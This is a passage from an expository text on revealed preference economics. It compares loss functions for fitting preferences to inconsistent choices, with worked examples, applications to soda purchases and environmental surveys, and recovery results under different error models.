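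The researchers also kept only about 11% of the households in the dataset, mainly by dropping those that made infrequent purchases or bought little soda. They removed a small number of others because their Varian indices were very poor, which may slightly favour the Varian loss in the comparison. The results therefore describe regular soda buyers who were at least moderately consistent, and bounds for the excluded households might be much wider.

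Combining thousands of products into two goods creates problems that none of the losses can detect. If a household switches from expensive orange juice to cheap bottled water, the data may show only a different quantity of "other drinks". Combining products can therefore make a household with stable tastes look inconsistent, or hide a change in its tastes. The result also does not identify which drinks would compensate for the soda, and an extra 63% of other drinks is worth little to a household if it consists of juice that nobody there likes.

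Timing is another difficulty. Soda keeps for months, so a household may stock up during a sale and buy none in the next two weeks. The analysis treats what the household buys in each period as a choice about how much to drink. Longer periods would reduce this problem but leave fewer observations, and so fewer chains of comparisons.

Studying drinks alone requires a further assumption. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues explain in *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) that applying Afriat's theorem to only some of a consumer's purchases makes sense under *weak separability*, meaning that the consumer ranks bundles of those goods the same way whatever else they buy. This could fail for a household that wants soda with pizza and juice with breakfast. Even if the assumption holds, the method can only rank bundles of drinks, so it cannot show whether a tax that changed drink prices would leave the household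 better or worse off overall.

### Bounding the value of environmental improvements

Some goods have no market prices, so researchers ask people to choose between hypothetical options. In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) adapts revealed preference methods to such choices. The application uses a survey of residents of the Southern Appalachian Mountains, where years of acid precipitation had damaged the ecosystem. Respondents chose from menus of investments to improve the health of features such as streams, forests and bird populations.

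In the simplest version, the value of an option is what the person would pay for its improvements minus its cost. Each choice limits what the improvements can be worth. If someone accepts one unit of improvement for $10 but rejects two units for $60, a unit is worth between $10 and $30 to them. With several kinds of improvement, linear programmes find the highest and lowest values that the choices allow.

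Suppose the same person also rejects one unit for $8, so that no value fits all three answers. Banzhaf then adds an error, measured in dollars, to the value of each option and looks for the smallest errors that explain every choice. Here, any value from $8 to $10 requires errors of $2 in total, and any other value requires more. For example, a value of $9 requires an error of $1 in each of the two conflicting answers.

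The contradiction has reduced the range from $20 to $2, even though it gives the analyst less reason to trust the answers. This can happen whenever the analyst reports only the best-fitting values. A looser standard helps prevent it. If the analyst accepts total errors of up to $6, the range widens to between $4 and $14.

Minimising the errors is essential, because errors of unlimited size could reconcile any choices with any value. Banzhaf illustrates this with five hypothetical choices. When the errors are drawn from a distribution that economists commonly assume, their absolute values add up to 3,661. Errors whose absolute values add up to 10 can explain the same choices with the same underlying value. The smaller errors also meet Banzhaf's requirement that the average error not depend on an option's characteristics.

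The full version drops the linear formula and assumes only that utility is continuous, increasing and quasi-concave, meaning that preferences are convex. The average household's willingness to pay for a given set of ecological improvements then lies between $44 and $210. A mixed logit model, which assumes particular distributions for tastes and for random errors in choices, gives a single estimate of $49.

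| Measure | Banzhaf's method | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to pay | $44 to $210 | $49 |
| Average size of the errors | About $0.75 | About $75 |

In Banzhaf's method, 97% of observations need no error, and 88% of households need none for any of the options they faced. Most respondents were much more consistent than the errors in the mixed logit model suggest. However, a person who answers only a few questions has few opportunities to contradict themselves, so the small errors are not strong evidence of stable preferences. They also can't be used to tell whether the remaining contradictions were mistakes because, as Banzhaf shows, a passing change in taste would produce the same choices.

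The upper end of such a range can depend on the researcher. If someone always chooses the option with the most improvement whatever it costs, their answers set no upper limit on the value of the improvement, and Banzhaf suggests imposing a defensible maximum. The method also assumes that unobserved features are unrelated to those in the data. This assumption is easier to defend in a survey that sets the prices than in a market where better products tend to cost more.

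If these assumptions hold, the bounds imply that a programme costing $40 per household would be worth its cost on average. The mixed logit estimate suggests that one costing $100 would not be, but the bounds show that the choices alone are not enough to determine this.

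## When the best-fitting preference is the true one

Banzhaf's bounds and the mixed logit estimate came from the same survey answers but relied on different assumptions about errors. Such assumptions matter for every loss. Minimising a loss selects the preference that best fits the choices by that measure, but whether it is the person's true preference depends on how the mistakes arose. A loss that suits one kind of mistake can select the wrong preference under another, however many choices the analyst observes.

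### Losses as likelihoods

The *likelihood* of a candidate preference is the probability that someone with that preference would make the observed choices, given an assumption about how errors occur. *Maximum likelihood* estimation selects the candidate with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood estimation, like ordinary least squares, is a way of minimising a loss. The Houtman-Maks, Swaps and least-squares losses each match a simple error process.

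Suppose that every menu has n options. The person picks the best one with probability 1 − μ and otherwise slips, picking each of the others with probability μ/(n − 1). If a ranking leaves k of N choices unexplained, its likelihood is

(1 − μ)^(N − k) × (μ/(n − 1))^k.

As long as the best option is more likely to be chosen than any other single option, each extra unexplained choice lowers the likelihood. Minimising the Houtman-Maks loss therefore maximises the likelihood, and the analyst does not need to know μ. This equivalence requires menus of equal size, because the Houtman-Maks loss counts every unexplained choice as one. With μ = 0.1, an unexplained choice divides the likelihood by 9 on a menu of two options and by 81 on a menu of ten, because each wrong option is less likely to be chosen from the longer menu.

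For the Swaps loss on menus, suppose instead that the second-best option is θ times as likely as the best, the third-best θ times as likely as the second-best, and so on, with θ below 1. On a menu of n options, the probability of choosing an option with r better ones is

θ^r / (1 + θ + … + θ^(n − 1)).

The denominator depends on the size of the menu but not on the ranking, so the likelihood is a constant times θ raised to the total number of better options passed over. The likelihood is highest where the Swaps loss is lowest, and this time the result holds even if the menus differ in size.

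If the diner who visited a restaurant 15 times ranks the dishes soup, salad, pasta, he passed over a better dish eight times. If he ranks them soup, pasta, salad, he did so nine times. With θ = 0.5, the orders are twice as probable under the first ranking. With equal random slips and μ = 0.1, the orders are nine times as probable under the second ranking, because it explains one more order from the shorter menu. The two losses rank salad and pasta differently because they correspond to different kinds of slips.

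Apesteguia and Ballester describe a nearly geometric process in which the person overlooks the best option with probability μ, then the second-best with probability μ, and so on down the ranking. With three options and μ = 0.1, the person chooses the best, second-best and worst options with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. An exactly geometric pattern would give the worst option a probability of 0.009.

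The least-squares loss matches normal errors in quantities. Suppose that the consumer aims for the best bundle on the budget line but misses it by a normally distributed distance with standard deviation σ. The likelihood is then a constant times

exp(−(sum of squared distances)/(2σ²)),

so the smallest sum gives the highest likelihood. In the running example, the smallest corrections to the first and second purchases had squared distances of 1.25 and 5. If σ is one unit, the purchases are about 6.5 times as probable under the first correction as under the second. If σ is two units, they are only 1.6 times as probable. The match is not exact near the ends of a budget line, where errors cannot be normal because quantities cannot be negative.

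The Varian loss has no equally simple match. An analyst could assume that purchases become less likely as they waste more of the budget, but the adjustment that makes the probabilities of all possible purchases add up to one depends on the utility function. Under 2a + b, for example, every bundle on the first budget line of the running example is equally good, so the function has a loss of zero on that trip whatever the consumer buys. Because 2a + b doesn't predict which of these bundles the consumer will buy, a function that predicts a bundle close to (4.5, 3) could have a higher likelihood even if it implies a little waste.

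The Swaps loss for budgets avoids this problem if the consumer can pick any bundle in the budget set and the probability density of picking a bundle falls exponentially with the size of the region preferred to it. Under any well-behaved utility function, the bundles with less than a tenth of the budget set ranked above them make up exactly a tenth of the set, and the same holds for every other fraction. The adjustment is therefore the same for all such functions.

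### A recovery theorem for the Swaps loss

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the Swaps loss on menus can identify the true ranking under much weaker assumptions. They assume that, for each pair of options, the person chose the truly better one at least as often as the worse one across all the observations in which both were on the menu, and more often if the data include a menu of just those two. The true ranking then minimises the Swaps loss, and it is the only ranking that does if every possible menu occurs in the data.

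Several standard models of mistakes satisfy the condition. In random utility models such as logit and probit, the person adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose x is truly better than y, but the errors lead the person to choose y. If x and y had exchanged errors, which is equally likely, the person would have chosen x. The person therefore chooses x more often than y. The two models of slips above also satisfy the condition, as do models in which controlling choices precisely takes effort.

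In the following example, the true order is x, y, z. The numbers are shares of all observations.

| Menu | Chose x | Chose y | Chose z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| y, z | – | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The person chose z more often than y from the short menu, but over both menus they chose y in 0.40 of observations and z in 0.30, so the condition holds for this pair. It also holds for x and y (0.30 against 0.20) and for x and z (0.30 against 0.05).

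| Ranking | Swaps loss | Houtman-Maks loss |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| x, z, y | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 |

The other four rankings do no better than 0.65 and 0.60. The Swaps loss therefore recovers the true order. The Houtman-Maks loss puts z above y because it ranks the two by the short menu alone, as in the restaurant example.

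The proof works by exchanging neighbours in the ranking. Any wrong ranking has two adjacent options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the loss only from observations in which both were available and the person chose one of them. Each choice of the truly better option then counts one less against the ranking, and each choice of the worse option counts one more. Under the theorem's condition, the loss cannot rise. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking, so no ranking has a lower loss than the true one. In the example, starting from z, y, x, the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 (y, z, x), then to 0.65 (y, x, z) and finally to 0.55 (x, y, z).

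The condition depends on how often the person faced each menu as well as how they chose. In the example, the full menu accounts for 55% of observations. If it accounted for less than about 29%, with the same behaviour on each menu, the person would choose z more often than y overall, and the Swaps loss would also select x, z, y. The models of mistakes listed above avoid this problem because they never make a worse option more likely to be chosen than a better one on any menu.

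### Salient, cheap and overlooked options

The Houtman-Maks loss can also succeed where the Swaps loss fails. If the best option on each menu is the one the person chooses most often, no ranking can explain more choices than the true one. But the person may still choose the third-best option more often than the second-best, which can give a different ranking a lower Swaps loss.

In an example from *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, the true order is again x, y, z. With probability 0.6, the person deliberates and picks the best option. Otherwise they pick by intuition, with probabilities proportional to 0.25 for x, 0.05 for y and 0.70 for z, perhaps because z is the most eye-catching. The menus {x, y, z} and {y, z} each make up 45% of observations, and {x, y} and {x, z} make up 5% each.

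The person chooses the best option at least 62% of the time on every menu, so the Houtman-Maks loss finds the true order. But they hardly ever choose y from the full menu. Over the menus that contain both y and z, they choose z in 29.4% of observations and y in 29.1%, so the Swaps loss selects the order x, z, y. If intuition ranked the options in the same order as deliberation, the Swaps ranking would be correct no matter how often each menu occurred.

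In the same example, if the person deliberates only 55% of the time, the Swaps index falls from about 0.444 to 0.443, so they look slightly more rational despite choosing the best option less often.

A lower index does not mean that the fitted ranking is more trustworthy. Suppose a person faces three pairs equally often and chooses x over y, y over z and z over x 70% of the time each. Their Swaps index is about 0.43. Another person chooses x over y, y over z and x over z 55% of the time each, which gives an index of 0.45. The second person's choices satisfy the recovery theorem's condition, but the first person's majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking satisfies it for them. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* criticises the Swaps index for largely failing to reflect such cycles.

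The Afriat and Varian losses can favor the wrong preference because they depend on prices. Suppose a diner with 10 to spend can order soup for 4 or pasta for 9. Soup is truly better, and the diner orders it 80% of the time. The budget would have to shrink by 60% to rule out soup but by only 10% to rule out pasta. Ranking soup first gives a Varian loss of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and ranking pasta first gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The Varian loss therefore ranks pasta first unless soup makes up more than about 86% of orders. The Afriat loss ignores frequencies, so it ranks pasta first even if the diner orders pasta only once in a thousand visits.

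Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that these two losses cannot recover the true ranking in general. But the Varian loss makes sense if people rarely pay 9 for one dish when they could have a better one for 4. Each order of pasta is then strong evidence that the diner likes it more. The inference fails if slips don't depend on price, for instance because an employer pays the bill.

Some consumers stop looking once they find a bundle that is good enough. If a consumer never wastes more than 30% of a budget, their true utility function has an Afriat loss of at most 0.30, but it does not necessarily have the lowest loss. In the running example, some functions with losses below 0.30 rank (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), and others rank it below. The analyst therefore cannot infer from this bound which bundle the consumer prefers, even though the function with the lowest loss ranks (4.5, 3) higher.

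The Swaps loss can select the wrong preference when people overlook options. Suppose that x is better than y, but a person notices x only 2% of the time and always notices y. They choose the best option they notice, so they choose y 98% of the time. The Swaps loss then ranks y first, with an index of only 0.02. The choices look almost perfectly consistent, and collecting more of them would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

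Apesteguia and Ballester suggest using the non-neutral Swaps index in such cases, which gives each pair its own penalty. Here the penalty for passing over x would have to be less than about 1/49 of the penalty for passing over y. To set these penalties, the analyst needs separate evidence about what the person notices, such as records of which products they looked at.

Chen and colleagues use consideration sets to interpret the Afriat loss. This approach is more general because the analyst can choose the sets and penalties to suit other models of attention. But the smallest departure from full attention that explains the data is not necessarily the most likely one. In the example, full attention and a preference for y explain nearly all the data.

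### What the indices reveal about error rates

Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, shows that the Afriat, Varian and Houtman-Maks indices are poor measures of how error-prone someone is, although researchers often use inconsistency indices this way. Dembo's main model assumes that a person with a stable preference makes their true choice with probability 1 − π and a random error with probability π. Under broad conditions, any positive error rate makes a violation of GARP practically certain once there are enough choices, so researchers can infer little about π from a violation.

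The Afriat index has the most serious problem. Adding purchases can never lower it, and with enough of them, errors will eventually produce the worst possible conflict or one very close to it. Dembo proves that the index therefore converges to a limit that depends on which errors and budgets are possible but not on how likely they are. Suppose a consumer repeatedly faces the two budgets of the running example, and errors can fall anywhere on the budget lines. In the worst conflict, they buy (6, 0) on the first budget and (0, 6) on the second, although each time the other bundle would have cost half as much. The index approaches 0.5 whether the consumer errs on 1% of trips or 40%.

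The Varian index can average over purchases, so one bad conflict does not determine it, but it depends on tastes as well as on the error rate. Suppose two consumers each face the same two budgets once, with a 10% chance of error on each purchase. An error means buying a random bundle on the budget line. One consumer cares only about the total number of units and intends to buy (0, 12) and then (12, 0). The other intends to spend five sixths of each budget on good 1, and so to buy (5, 2) and then (10, 1).

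A violation requires more than 4 units of good 1 in the first bundle and more than 4 units of good 2 in the second. For the first consumer, this takes an error on both trips and happens about 0.1% of the time. For the second, an error on the second trip can be enough, and a violation happens about 3.1% of the time. So although the two consumers are equally careless, their expected Varian indices differ.

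The Houtman-Maks index understates the number of errors. If the true choices are consistent, removing every error restores consistency, so the smallest removal that restores it cannot be larger than the number of errors. It is often smaller, because many errors do not create an inconsistency. Each of these two consumers makes 0.2 errors on average over the two trips, but the average Houtman-Maks index is 0.001 for one and 0.031 for the other.

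Dembo estimates the error rate from the pattern of direct contradictions between choices. True choices never contradict each other, so a choice that contradicts many others is probably an error. The method gives error rates between about 5% and 14% for the middle half of the 47 subjects in Choi and colleagues' portfolio experiment. It requires an assumption about how errors are distributed, and its estimates can also be biased. In one set of simulations with a true error rate of 30%, the average estimate was about 27%.

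One can reply that the indices measure how close the observed choices come to perfect consistency, not an error rate. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the Afriat index this way. They explain it in terms of wasted money, and that explanation holds whatever process produced the purchases.

The reply works as long as the analyst is only describing a given set of purchases. It does not justify saying that one shopper is more careless than another, particularly if their tastes or the lengths of their datasets differ. Claims like that require an explicit model of errors, such as Dembo's or the model of mismeasured prices and quantities in Aguiar and Kashaev's *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018).

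Dembo's results also concern the lowest value of each loss, not the preference that attains it. If random slips are equally likely and all menus are the same size, the ranking that minimises the Houtman-Maks loss is the maximum-likelihood ranking, even when the lowest loss is smaller than the number of slips.

### Learning a preference from noisy pairs

When every menu has two options, the person can pass over at most one better option in each choice. The Swaps and Houtman-Maks losses are therefore the same, and minimising either means finding the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove that this estimate converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows, even when the options form a continuum, such as all bundles of goods.

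For the true preference to fit best on average, the person only has to choose the better option of each pair with a probability above one half. This probability can vary from pair to pair in any way, and the analyst doesn't need to know it. If it is 0.6 for every pair, the true preference disagrees with 40% of choices on average, while a preference that reverses a tenth of the pairs disagrees with 42%.

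A small sample may not reveal this difference. If the two preferences disagree on 10 of 100 pairs, the rival fits better about 17% of the time and ties about 20% of the time. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the rival fits better less than 2% of the time.

Convergence also requires conditions on the experiment and on the preferences that the analyst admits:

- The experimenter draws the pairs at random and independently, so that every region of options has some chance of appearing and the person is almost never indifferent between the two.
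- The preferences are *locally strict*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
- The set of admitted preferences is closed, so a sequence of them cannot converge to a preference outside the set.

An example with error-free choices shows why the set has to be closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the person prefers larger numbers. The analyst considers a utility function that is 1 at zero, falls steeply to 0 at 1/k and then rises steadily back to 1. If the experiment has used neither zero nor any number between zero and 1/k, this function explains every choice. As the experiment tests smaller numbers, the analyst can keep raising k so that the function still fits perfectly. The resulting preferences converge to one that ranks zero as high as 1,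 although zero is the person's least preferred option. With noisy choices, too large a set of preferences also lets the analyst fit the noise.

For bundles of goods, the result holds if the admitted preferences always rank a bundle with more of every good strictly higher and satisfy a weak form of transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w. Requiring full transitivity would generally leave the set open. The analyst can use the larger set even if the person's preferences are fully transitive, because any violations in the estimate disappear in the limit.

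The guaranteed convergence can be very slow. Suppose a person has expected-utility preferences over lotteries with three prizes, and the probability of a correct choice always exceeds some fixed number greater than one half. Chambers and colleagues derive a number of choices that is sufficient to estimate these preferences to a given precision. That number grows with the sixteenth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 65,536. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an experiment may need far fewer choices.

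Observing more choices does not correct for errors that make a person more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. The proof requires the true preference to disagree with fewer choices than any other preference does, and this condition does not hold if the person usually overlooks the better option.

### When direct and indirect evidence conflict

An analyst who wants to avoid assumptions about mistakes can use a welfare relation proposed by Bernheim and Rangel and, independently, by Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman. It ranks x above y only if the person never chose y when x was available, so it leaves many pairs unranked. If a diner chooses soup over pasta 999 times and pasta over soup once, the relation ranks neither above the other.

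Apesteguia and Ballester give an example in which the relation and the Swaps loss lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows a version with 100 choices.

| Menu | Choice | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 49 |
| y, z | y | 49 |
| x, y, z | y | 1 |
| x, z | z | 1 |

The ranking x, y, z explains all but the last two choices. In each of those, the person passed over one better option, so the ranking's Swaps loss is 0.02. Any ranking that puts y above x or z above y has a loss of at least 0.49. The ranking with the lowest Swaps loss therefore puts x above z.

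Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks z above x, because the person had both available only twice and never chose x. It also ranks y above z, because the person never chose z when y was available. It doesn't rank x and y directly, because the person chose each at least once when both were available. But the only complete ranking consistent with the other two comparisons is y, z, x, which contradicts the 49 choices of x over y.

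The disagreement is about whether choices that do not involve both x and z can reveal how the person ranks them. The Swaps loss uses such indirect evidence. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x must be better than z, and the two contrary choices look like slips next to the 98 that fit. This argument is persuasive if the person has one transitive ranking and makes occasional slips. With geometric slips and θ = 0.5, the 100 choices are 2⁴⁷ times as probable under the ranking x, y, z as under y, z, x.

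The argument is weaker if the person's preferences depend on the menu. Suppose x is a cheap wine, y a mid-priced one and z an expensive one. The person prefers the cheaper of two wines when their prices are close, but distrusts it when the gap is wide. This person chooses z over x deliberately, and the 98 other choices are weak evidence about that comparison. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks this pair correctly, though based on only two choices.

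Further choices between x and z would help settle the matter. If the person chose x in most of them, the original choice of z would look like a slip, though even one choice of x would be enough for Bernheim and Rangel's relation to leave the pair unranked. If the person kept choosing z, the ranking with the lowest Swaps loss would still put x first until the 48th further choice. The two rankings would then nearly tie, with 50 better options passed over under x, y, z and 49 under y, z, x. By then, it would be hard to believe that the person had a stable preference and occasionally slipped, because their choices would be consistent within each pair but form a cycle across the three pairs.
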